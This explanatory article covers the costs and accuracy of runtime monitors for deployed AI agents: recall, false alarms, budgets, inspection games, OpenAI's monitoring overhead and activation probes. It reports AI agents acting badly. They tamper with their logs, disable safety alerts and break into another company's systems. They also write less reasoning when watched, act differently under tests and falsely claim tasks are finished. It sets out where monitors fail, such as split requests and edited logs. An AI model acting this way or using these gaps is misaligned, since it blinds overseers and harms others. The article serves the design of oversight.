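# How much computing power to spend on monitoring deployed AI systems

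## What a runtime monitor does, and how its cost and accuracy are measured

A runtime monitor checks what an AI model does once people are using it and flags anything that looks wrong. It can examine the requests that go into the model, the text that comes out, the actions the model takes through software tools, or the numbers inside the model while it runs. Tests before release cover only the situations that somebody thought of, so developers keep checking for as long as the model is in use. The stronger monitors are AI models too, so running them takes additional inference (the running of a trained model to produce outputs), and whoever deploys a model at scale has to decide how much computing power to use for monitoring.

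A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, writing a command, reading the result and writing the next command. Suppose a programmer asks one to clean up old branches, the parallel versions of a program that pile up during development, and leaves it alone for an hour. The agent lists the branches on the company's shared server and deletes those whose names fit a pattern. The programmer may have meant only the copies on her own laptop. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a very similar incident from the company's log of misbehaviour by its coding agent, Claude Code.

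When the hour is over, a second model reads the transcript, which contains the request, the agent's messages, each command and each result. It scores how suspicious the hour looks, without redoing the work. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes this sort of monitor by which part of the transcript it reads, when it gives a score, and how it arrives at the score. The paper's own monitors score from 1 to 10 and average several attempts. The operator picks a threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a flag.

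Reading the transcript afterwards is asynchronous monitoring, which checks actions after they happen while the system carries on. A blocking monitor checks an action before it takes effect, so it could have saved the branches. An asynchronous monitor can only alert someone to restore them from a backup, if one exists. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview therefore calls asynchronous monitoring unsuitable for irreversible actions.

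### The kinds of monitor and what each can see

Fixed rules match the text of commands or outputs against patterns, such as a list of forbidden commands. They use almost no computing power. A rule-based monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) took a median of 7 microseconds per transcript, compared with 3.6 seconds of model time for the work it checked. But on three open-weight models, the answers it held back were no more likely to be wrong than answers picked at random. Rules match the text of an action without assessing its purpose. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, a set of static rules flagged 86% of the rogue runs and 78% of the harmless ones.

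An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states while the model runs. It may detect information that never appears in the model's text, and it takes little extra computing power because the monitored model has already done most of the computation. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use one.

A reviewer model is a language model that reads a transcript and judges whether the behaviour in it is a problem. The operator chooses what text it reads, which may include the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts). Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the results of its commands from what its reviewer reads, partly so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer. Putting them back made the reviewer worse on a test set of overeager actions. When shown only commands, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous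 actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Accuracy also depends on what the reviewer is asked to judge. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Reviewers that judged the content of the conversation did barely better than chance, while those that judged the agent's actions were nearly perfect.

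An investigating agent can look beyond the transcript by opening log files, running searches and comparing sessions. The closest public example is probably OpenAI's review of incidents in which its agents got into government websites without authorisation. The Indian Express reports that the company uses AI to help sift 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

Finally, people can act as monitors. They can ask a colleague what the programmer meant, but their attention lapses. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company's February 2026 risk report describes such reviews as weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Anthropic says the likely reason is that almost none of the reviews turn up anything malicious, so people stop expecting it.

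All of these monitors struggle with subtle failures, in which each step of a harmful behaviour looks ordinary and detecting the harm takes context or careful reasoning. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current systems tend to miss slow and persistent attempts, coordination between agents, the use of permitted tools for unintended purposes, and agents that edit their own logs. Roughly one in five of the OpenAI agents involved in a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had tried to tamper with their activity records, and a reviewer reading an altered record gets a false account of what the agent did. Monitorability is researchers' term for how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does.

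### Recall, false alarms and rare harm

Four quantities describe a monitor's accuracy in use:

- Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that the monitor flags. Some works give the miss rate, which is 100% minus recall.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake.
- The base rate is how often harmful cases occur in all the activity under watch.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful.

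Lowering a monitor's threshold raises both its recall and its false-positive rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a test in January 2026 in which agents carried out a small secret task while working on an official one. A monitor scored each transcript from 0 to 1, and METR set the threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would be flagged. For one pairing of agent and monitor, the threshold was 0.12. In one of those runs, the agent slipped a planted phrase into a notes file and then searched the file to confirm it was there. The monitor scored that run 0.03. A threshold of 0.03 would have flagged it, along with every innocent run that scored between 0.03 and 0.12.

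The same trade-off appears across models. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed less misbehaviour than some weaker monitors did, but raised moderately more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For agents that test the security of computer systems, *ScopeJudge* (2026) treats a miss as the actual harm, because the agent attacks a system that was off limits, and a false alarm as one more interruption for a human. However, a human who is interrupted too often stops reading the alerts properly.

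When harm is rare, a monitor raises far more false alarms than people expect. Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 transcripts a day through a monitor, 10 of them are harmful, and recall is 90%. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 whatever its false-positive rate, which affects only how many harmless transcripts it flags along with them.

| False-positive rate | Harmful transcripts caught | False alarms a day | Precision |
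|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | about 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | about 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | about 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 10 | about 47% |

With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, nearly all the possible improvement in precision comes from lowering the false-positive rate, *f*. In the 0.01% row, perfect recall would catch one more harmful transcript and raise precision from about 8% to about 9%, while cutting *f* by another factor of ten would raise it to about 47%. Perfect recall may still be worth pursuing if the extra transcript is an important one.

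Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in use unless the base rates match. The best reviewer model in *StepShield* has 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate, which gives a precision of 60% on a test set where 8.1% of runs are rogue. On the million transcripts above, that reviewer would raise about 56,000 false alarms and catch nine or ten harmful cases.

Whether one in 100,000 is a realistic base rate depends heavily on what counts as harmful. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was dishonest about certain rule-breaking actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, or 2 in a million. That figure comes from an automated monitor, so it excludes anything the monitor missed. Milder trouble is much more common. Google DeepMind has run a monitor over about a million coding-agent tasks. The company wrote in a blog post, quoted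 in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* (2026), that most flagged events involve no hostile intent and more often come from agents that misread the task or are too eager to finish it. With the same monitor and threshold, a team that wants to hear about careless deletions would count many of those flags as correct, while a team looking only for deliberate sabotage would count nearly all of them as false alarms.

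### Why an average score is not enough

Papers often summarize a monitor's accuracy with its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. But the AUROC averages over every threshold, including impractical ones that would flag half of all traffic.

Two monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of harmful cases at a low false-positive rate. For example, one monitor might score half of the harmful cases above every harmless case and scatter the other half at random among the harmless ones. Another might scatter all the harmful cases at random among the harmless cases that score in the more suspicious half. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a 1% false-positive rate the first catches just over 50% of the harmful cases and the second catches 2%.

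Measured gaps can be nearly as wide. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. When each method is allowed to flag 10% of all runs, a detector based on the structure of the run finds 72% of these false claims, while the strongest reviewer model finds 13%. The F1 score, another common summary, combines precision and recall, so it changes with the base rate of the test set. Pramod and colleagues reject it for that reason and report recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

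Their limit is a false-positive rate of 10%, and METR's is 5%. Those are sensible settings for comparing monitors, but on a million transcripts a day they would produce roughly 100,000 and 50,000 false alarms. To be 95% confident that a monitor's rate is below 0.01%, a tester has to run it on about 30,000 harmless transcripts and get no false alarms.

Recall is even harder to measure, because real harmful cases are scarce. Anthropic's system missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions it was tested on, but with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. Anthropic also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, of which the system missed only 5.7%. The two sets cover different behaviour, so the gap does not prove that artificial tests overstate recall, but it is a reason for caution about recall figures based on them.

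The meaning of a reported rate depends on the unit being counted and the timing of the flags. If a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags 0.01% of them, and errors are independent, a session of 250 actions has about a 2.5% chance of at least one false alarm. In one transcript from Pramod and colleagues, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 counts towards ordinary recall, although the data has already been sent. Pramod and colleagues therefore also count how often the first flag falls between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm. By that measure, all their monitors did poorly on attacks in which a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces.

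### Four costs, and the one that overhead measures

The computing power a monitor uses depends on the size of the monitoring model and on how many tokens (word fragments) it reads and writes. Frequent rereading can greatly increase the number of tokens. If a transcript has 100 messages of 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads it once at the end reads 50,000 tokens, while one that rereads everything so far after each message reads about 2.5 million, roughly fifty times as many. Reusing stored computation from earlier readings can avoid much of this extra computation.

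Blocking monitoring slows the agent, which must wait for each verdict. To avoid delaying routine coding, Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside the user's project without a check and relies on the version history to undo mistakes. Human approval is even slower, and *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes it as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

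Human review adds to the cost of monitoring because somebody has to read the flags. According to Anthropic's February report, its internal coding monitor raises around 10,000 flags a week; other models filter and summarise most of them, and a researcher reads about 20 full transcripts. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that the reader often needs knowledge of the field. For example, a general alert-handler can't settle whether an agent at a bank made a defensible judgement about a client.

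Fourth, a monitor sometimes stops useful work. Anthropic's system blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so an agent that takes 250 harmless checked actions will have about one blocked on average. If each block ended the session, only about 37% of such sessions would finish. To let long tasks continue after a false alarm, the system instead tells the agent why it refused the action, and the agent tries another way. The system stops to call a human only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

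Monitoring overhead is the compute that monitors use, as a percentage of the inference compute used by the systems they watch. If an agent's hour of work takes 100 units of compute and its monitor takes 5, the overhead is 5%. Overhead is the easiest cost to measure and compare between systems. For example, Srikumar and Nguyen cite a fall from 23% to about 1% for one set of Anthropic's classifiers. But overhead leaves out delay, human review, blocked work and log storage. Srikumar and Nguyen expect log storage to become impractical for a bank that records every step its agents take.

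Overhead also doesn't measure coverage, the share of a system's activity that any monitor examines. A company can spend 1% on a light check of everything or on a thorough reading of a small sample, and the two will catch different things. Nor does the percentage account for differences in the cost of compute. A reviewer that runs overnight on idle compute, capacity that the company pays for but does not need at that moment, has the same overhead as one that uses the same amount of compute at noon, when the chips would otherwise serve paying customers.

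## How much monitoring is worth paying for

A check is worth making when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. For a single case, such as one coding session, the rule is to check if

chance of harm × chance that the monitor catches it in time × loss prevented > compute + false-positive rate × cost of human review.

With *b*, *r* and *f* again standing for the base rate, recall and the false-positive rate, *L* for the loss, *c* for the price of the compute and *h* for the price of one human review, that becomes

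*brL* > *c* + *fh*.

Here *r* counts only catches early enough to prevent the loss. The formula leaves out the cost of reviewing true alarms, which is tiny when harm is rare.

Suppose one session in 100,000 causes harm, the monitor catches half of the harmful sessions in time, and each catch prevents a loss of $1 million. The expected benefit of checking one session is 0.00001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $5. Each check costs $0.20 in compute. The monitor also wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, and each false alarm costs $20 in staff time to clear, which adds $0.20 per session. The company should run the check, because it costs $0.40 per session and saves an expected $5.

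If the loss is only $10,000, the benefit falls to $0.05 and the check costs more than it saves. This would be true even if compute were free, because the false alarms alone cost $0.20 a session. The company would need a monitor that raises fewer false alarms, or a cheaper way to clear them. The original monitor takes 200,000 checks on average to catch one harmful session. At $0.40 a check, that costs $80,000, so checking saves money only if the loss is greater than that.

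### Paying for a stronger monitor

That calculation compares monitoring with no monitoring, so the benefit it shows for an expensive monitor includes all the harm that a cheap one would have caught anyway. To decide how strong the monitor should be, the company should instead compare the extra cost of each upgrade with the extra loss it prevents.

Suppose a larger reviewer model uses five times the compute and raises recall from 50% to 60%, with the same false-positive rate. The upgrade costs $0.80 more per session and prevents $1 more of expected loss (0.00001 × 0.1 × $1,000,000), so it is only just worth buying. If another fivefold increase in compute raised recall by another ten points, it would cost an extra $4 per session to prevent another $1 of expected loss.

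| Compute per session | Recall | Expected loss prevented | Total cost, with false alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 50% | $5 | $0.40 | $4.60 |
| $1.00 | 60% | $6 | $1.20 | $4.80 |
| $5.00 | 70% | $7 | $5.20 | $1.80 |

The company would be $3 a session better off with the middle monitor than with the most expensive one. The most expensive one still saves more than it costs, so a manager who looked only at the total might approve it.

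Lowering the threshold also raises recall, but it adds false alarms instead of compute. In the example, one percentage point of recall is worth $0.10 a session and one percentage point of false positives costs $0.20, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra point of false positives brings more than two points of recall.

Choosing a better threshold can only achieve so much. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies monitors that block an agent's actions before they take effect. For a fixed stream of cases and fixed information, each miss rate has a lowest possible rate of wrongly blocked actions, and combining monitors that use the same information cannot lower it further. A real monitor may fall well short of that limit, so extra compute can still help by making better use of the same transcript. Improving beyond the limit requires new information, such as network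 logs that the first monitor did not use.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, works through a choice of threshold for an imaginary customer-service system. A language model drafts replies, and in 2% of them it confuses the people involved and addresses the wrong person. Munigety assumes that an error costs $50 if it reaches the customer and that a false alarm costs $0.42, which is about 30 seconds of a senior employee's time. The expected cost per reply is

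*b*(1 − *r*) × $50 + (1 − *b*)*f* × $0.42.

Without a monitor, the errors cost $1,000 per 1,000 replies. Munigety tried a range of thresholds for a monitor that reads the model's internal activations, both alone and together with a hand-written sentence parser. The activation monitor alone at a high threshold was cheapest. It had 99% recall and almost no false alarms, and reduced the expected cost to $8.96. Flagging a draft only when both monitors flagged it limited recall to 94% at most, and each lost point of recall costs $10 per 1,000 replies. Flagging a draft when either monitor flagged it added false alarms, and the extra cost was worthwhile only when Munigety raised the error rate to 20%.

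Munigety also concludes that requiring agreement is best when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. The formula implies the opposite, because the best arrangement in that case is the one that misses least.

The dollar figures are assumptions, and the model is GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. The model made no mistakes on the basic version of the task, so the 99% seems to measure how well the monitor recognised names in short template sentences. Nobody has shown that the monitor would catch real errors at that rate.

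The formula also leaves out the cost of compute. This hardly matters for a monitor that reuses the model's own activations, but a separate reviewer model at $0.20 a reply would add $200 per 1,000 replies. At $1 a reply, it would cost as much as the errors. The low price of human review also makes the result look better. In another of Munigety's tests, the activation monitor wrongly flagged 4% of reworded prompts. Reviewing those false alarms would cost about $16 per 1,000 replies at $0.42 a review, but about $780 at $20.

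### Spending a fixed budget

A company often sets its monitoring budget before deciding where to spend it. To prevent the most loss, it should rank the possible checks by expected loss prevented per dollar and fund them in that order until the money runs out.

Suppose the budget is $1,000 a day. At $0.40 a check that buys 2,500 checks, and the monitor again catches half of the harmful sessions. The company's agents do three kinds of work:

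| Work | Sessions a day | Chance of harm | Loss | Expected loss prevented per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing live servers | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $50 |
| Editing customer records | 4,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000,000 | $5 |
| Drafting documents | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | $0.05 |

If the company spreads its 2,500 checks evenly over all 105,000 sessions, it prevents about $1,800 of expected loss a day. If it checks every server session and uses the other 1,500 checks on customer records, it prevents $57,500 a day for the same money.

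The last dollar in that plan prevents $12.50 of loss, which is a strong argument for a larger budget. Another $1,000 a day would cover the remaining customer-record sessions and prevent a further $12,500.

Upgrading a check and checking more sessions draw on the same budget. Using the larger reviewer model on a server session costs $0.80 more and prevents $10 more of expected loss. The same $0.80 would pay for light checks on two more customer-record sessions, which together would also prevent $10. When a company has spent its budget well, the last dollar spent on each use prevents the same expected loss. Otherwise, the company could prevent more by moving money from one use to another.

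The company therefore concentrates its checks on the riskier sessions and doesn't check the drafting sessions. This is right if the company's estimates are accurate and nothing exploits the lack of checks on drafting.

### Estimating the chance of harm

Developers sometimes misjudge where the risk lies. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). These were internal use of its most advanced models and those models' largest reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. But the attack on Hugging Face started in internal cybersecurity tests where the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running, the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI reports in *OpenAI*.

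Tests before release give only a rough estimate of how often a model will misbehave in use, partly because a model that recognises a test may act differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that reason a lot about how they are being evaluated and that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Those tests would have overstated the risk, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests could help to compare models even where they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

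A rough estimate of how many sessions are harmful is often enough to decide whether to check. With a $1 million loss and the original $0.40 check, checking pays if more than one session in 1.25 million is harmful. A company that puts the rate anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 should check. If the loss is $100,000, the break-even rate is 1 in 125,000, which falls inside that range, so the company needs a better estimate.

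The rate of harmful sessions is hard to estimate. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 1.25 million, the company would need about 3.75 million sessions and would have to know that every one was harmless. Checking a randomly chosen session also improves the estimate that guides later spending, which is a benefit the formula leaves out.

Recall is also uncertain, and it may fall. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports evidence that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. If recall in the original example fell from 50% to 25%, the benefit of a check would drop from $5 to $2.50. The formula would then justify spending less on that monitor, but the additional harm it missed would make a different kind of monitor worth more.

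An accurate recall figure can also be misleading, because the formula multiplies average recall by average loss. This works only if the monitor catches expensive failures about as often as cheap ones. Suppose half of the harmful sessions cost $1.9 million each and the monitor catches 20% of them, while the other half cost $100,000 each and it catches 80%. Average recall is 50% and the average loss is $1 million, as in the original example, but a check prevents $2.30 of expected loss instead of $5. This pattern could easily arise if the most damaging behaviour is also the hardest to notice.

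Monitoring also depends on someone acting on a flag in time. A flag raised on Friday night does little good if nobody reads it until Monday. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's alerts reach people only in working hours. If agents run around the clock but people respond for only 40 of the 168 hours in a week, a monitor with 50% recall catches about 12% of urgent cases while someone is there to act. The original check would still be worth running, with about $1.20 of benefit for $0.40, but the upgrade to the larger reviewer model would not, because its extra benefit would fall to about $0.24 for $0.80. The company would do better to spend the $0.80 on night staff or on a system that pauses the agent automatically.

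### Extreme and irreversible losses

The $1 million loss might be the average of very different outcomes. Suppose 99% of harmful sessions cost $10,000 and the other 1% cost $99 million. The average is still about $1 million, but nearly all of it comes from disasters that happen once in ten million sessions. If we leave those out, a check prevents $0.05 of expected loss and isn't worth making. Whether monitoring is worth paying for then depends on how often such a disaster happens, how much it costs, and whether the monitor would catch it, and the company has probably never seen one.

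A single loss of $99 million also adds as much to an average as 99 losses of $1 million. A company should be willing to pay extra to avoid the large loss if that loss would bankrupt it but it could absorb the smaller ones over several years.

Bankruptcy also limits what a company can lose, however much damage it does to others. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. A developer that counts only its own losses will buy less monitoring than one that counts everybody's, and the difference is greatest for the worst outcomes. Regulators therefore have a reason to set a minimum level of monitoring, even if they trust developers to calculate correctly.

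Some companies may prefer not to put a price on a catastrophe. They can instead set a maximum miss rate and choose the monitor that meets it with the fewest false alarms. Ray describes how to choose the threshold from a sample of known violations. This guarantees the miss rate on average, as long as future violations resemble the sample. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% requires at least 99 examples. With fewer, the only threshold that qualifies may be one that blocks everything. The guarantee fails if an attacker disguises the violations.

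For irreversible actions, limiting the possible loss may be cheaper than monitoring for it. Ray uses the example of an assistant that can send emails and transfer money. A simple counter can enforce a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient without judgement, but a rule against emailing personal information needs a fallible judge to decide what counts as personal. If a limit reduces the possible loss from $1 million to $10,000, the $0.40 check from the original example is no longer worth buying.

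Isolation has a similar effect. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Suppose a sealed environment prevents nine out of ten harmful sessions from doing damage. The benefit of a check then falls from $5 to $0.50, which barely covers the check's cost. But this holds only if the isolation works, and OpenAI cites the attack as the reason it no longer relies on isolation alone.

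### When the watched system reacts to the checks

So far we have treated the chance of harm as fixed, like the share of faulty parts on a production line. But an agent that pursues its own goal might change its behavior depending on where and how often the company checks, as tax evaders and smugglers do.

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) models a human offender who weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. In this model, rare checks can deter as well as frequent ones if the penalty is large enough.

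Robert Townsend (1979) studied a lender who can find out a borrower's true income only by paying for an audit. In his basic model, the lender audits only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay in full, since nobody gains by falsely claiming to have the money. Similarly, a monitor for an AI agent should check the claims that would let the agent stop working, so a report that a task is finished deserves more scrutiny than an admission that it failed. Townsend also found that auditing a random sample of the suspicious claims can be better than auditing all of them.

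Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir survey a more general version of the problem in *Inspection Games* (2002). In the simplest game, an inspector decides whether to check and an inspectee decides whether to break a rule. The inspectee breaks the rule if the inspector never checks and complies if the inspector always checks, but then the inspector could save money by stopping. The game has no stable outcome in which both sides act predictably, so each chooses at random.

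To see how much checking deters, let *g* be what the inspectee gains from an unnoticed violation and *F* what it loses if the inspector catches it. The inspector checks a random share *q* of cases with recall *r*, so the chance of a catch is *qr*. Breaking the rule stops paying once

*q* > *g* / (*r*(*g* + *F*)).

If the penalty for breaking a rule is nine times the gain and recall is 50%, checking slightly more than 20% of cases is enough to deter the inspectee. If recall is 10%, checking every case leaves the inspectee with nothing to gain or lose by breaking the rule. If recall is below 10%, no amount of checking deters the inspectee at this penalty.

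In the stable outcome, the inspectee breaks the rule just often enough for checking to break even, so that *brL* = *c* + *fh*. With the original numbers, that is one violation in 1.25 million sessions, and halving the cost of a check would halve that rate. The company therefore can't look up the chance of harm for the expected-loss rule before it decides how much to check, because that chance depends on the cost and quality of the checks.

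An inspector who can credibly commit to a checking rate does better still. In the models that Avenhaus and colleagues survey, the inspector can get full compliance by announcing a rate slightly above the threshold and sticking to it. The checks then find nothing, so each one looks like a waste of money under the expected-loss rule. But if the company cut them for that reason, the violations would come back.

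Random checks help because an agent that can predict which sessions go unread can save its misbehaviour for those. In the budget example, nobody reads the drafting sessions. Moving 125 of the 2,500 daily checks from customer records to randomly chosen drafting sessions would reduce the expected loss prevented by only about $620, from $57,500. Each drafting session would have a 1-in-800 chance of being checked, which is too low to deter much. But the company would read 3,750 of those sessions a month and might discover that its estimate of their risk was wrong.

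The analogy with human offenders is weakest on punishment. A person who is caught loses money or freedom. A developer can retrain a model or shut it down, but nobody knows whether a given model takes that into account when it acts, so there may be no real number to put in for *F*. If the developer penalises a model in training for every flag, the model may learn to avoid flags instead of avoiding harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites earlier OpenAI research warning that chain-of-thought monitoring can lead a model to hide its intent. A larger penalty would then lower the monitor's recall, which could cancel out the penalty's deterrent effect.

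Many failures are mistakes rather than choices. An agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong files isn't considering whether it will be checked. Random checks catch some of these mistakes but don't deter them, so it is reasonable to treat the chance of harm from them as fixed.

Announcing the checks can also backfire. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when researchers told it that they were monitoring its chain of thought. An agent may also interfere with the inspector. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI's agents weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off its alerts during two coding tasks, and the company could not yet explain why. The simple inspection game leaves out such interference because it treats recall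 as fixed.

Copying can also help the company, because thousands of sessions may run the same model and the company can learn something about all of them from one catch. Suppose it checks 5% of sessions at random with 50% recall. Any single attempt at sabotage then has a 2.5% chance of being caught, but if 100 copies each try once, the company has about a 92% chance of catching at least one, and could then stop the rest. This protects well against harm that takes many attempts, but very little against a single irreversible act.

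Even a monitor with known recall may perform differently once it starts blocking actions. An agent that can't make a transfer may try another way, and recordings made before the monitor was in place don't contain such attempts. Ray shows that such recordings may not be enough to predict how the agent and the monitor will perform together. To find out, the company has to run the agent with the monitor switched on.

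### What OpenAI spends

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. The system runs lightweight classifiers on every token and passes suspicious cases to investigators that use more compute. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, the company concluded that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it then extended the requirement to all inference in which Astra uses tools. Some press reports wrongly said the rule covered all Astra inference.

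This roughly matches the fixed-budget rule. An agent with tools can do more damage than a model that only writes text, and a more capable model can do more with the same tools. OpenAI's requirement uses capability and access as stand-ins for the chance and size of a loss, which are much harder to measure.

The 20% is a share of the compute used for monitored inference, not of all OpenAI's compute. If monitored inference makes up 30% of the company's compute, monitoring adds 20% of 30%, or 6%. The 30% is an illustration because, according to The Next Web, OpenAI did not disclose the real share. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* makes the related point that OpenAI isn't devoting 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment.

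eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) gets this wrong when it describes the figure as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Even on a cluster that ran nothing except monitored inference and the monitors, the monitors would use 20 units out of every 120, or one-sixth. On a training cluster the share would be smaller, because updating the model also takes compute and doesn't count as inference.

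OpenAI adds that the computing power used for monitoring varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. One reason may be that some work gets more compute-intensive checks from the start. By late October, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI was sending its largest reinforcement-learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, straight to a reviewer model without first screening them with lightweight classifiers.

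Whether 20% is sensible depends on the same quantities as before. Suppose an agent session uses $5 of inference, monitoring it costs $1, and false alarms add $0.20. With 50% recall, the monitoring pays for itself if the expected loss per session is above $2.40, equivalent to a 1-in-417,000 chance of losing $1 million. That threshold seems low for an agent with serious hacking abilities and access to tools.

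But a false alarm on this kind of work probably costs more than $20. When its system raises a highest-priority alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If pausing a large training run wastes $100,000 of computing time, one such mistake in every 100,000 sessions adds an average of $1 to the cost of each session, which is as much as the monitoring compute costs.

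The August post gives no recall or false-positive rates, so an outsider can't work out how much the last few percentage points of overhead improve monitoring. Monitoring with 10% overhead might catch almost as much, or monitoring with 30% might catch a good deal more.

For now, OpenAI bears the cost. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson told The Register that the cost reflects internal research and that the company will not pass it on to customers. The monitoring still uses money and chips that could have gone to research or products. The statement leaves open who will pay for monitoring customers' own use of the models. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its most advanced models in most external settings as well as internal ones.

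OpenAI made the 20% estimate itself, before that expansion, and no outside organisation appears to have published a measurement of the overhead. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested an earlier version of the monitoring system and found gaps in its coverage, but those findings can't be used to check the 20% estimate.

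## Cheap monitors that reuse the model's own computation

An activation probe reduces *c*, the compute term in the expected-loss rule, almost to zero because it reads internal states that the language model already computes to produce its next word. These states are lists of numbers, one for each token, which the model revises at every layer. Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model with about nine billion parameters, has 42 layers and a list of 3,584 numbers per token. The simplest probe takes the list from one layer, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

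If the internal state is *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, the weights are *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ and *a* is a constant, the probe's score is

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *a*.

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) turns the score *s* into a probability. Suppose the state has only three numbers (2, −1 and 0.5), the weights are 1.5, 2 and 4, and *a* is −1. The score is 3 − 2 + 2 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 88%. If the threshold is 80%, the probe raises a flag.

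On Gemma-2-9B, the probe takes 3,584 multiplications per token. The model itself does roughly nine billion, about one for each parameter, so the probe adds about one multiplication for every 2.5 million the model already does. A reviewer model has to compute its own internal states from scratch, and the prompted reviewers that Pramod and colleagues ran on their own machines wrote five judgements for every score.

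Measurements of real systems agree that probes add very little overhead. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found that copying one layer's states out of a seven-billion-parameter model caused no measurable delay with one request at a time, and a 0.067% delay with eight. These figures exclude running the probe itself. In *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026), a language model that checked an agent's reasoning every two steps added about 11% overhead, while a probe added no measurable overhead. The study had only 35 training examples with approximate labels, so it is better evidence about overhead than about accuracy.

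### Training a probe

To train a probe, developers collect examples labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the model and save the internal states. An algorithm then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, to make the probe's probabilities match the labels. The usual penalty for a mismatch is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A harmful example adds a penalty of 0.1 if the probe gives it a 90% probability of being harmful, and 2.3 if the probe gives it 10%.

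Labeled examples are often the main expense of a probe. It needs them to learn what to look for, whereas a reviewer model needs only a written description. Real examples of harm are rare, but developers can write artificial ones or have a larger model label transcripts, perhaps on idle compute.

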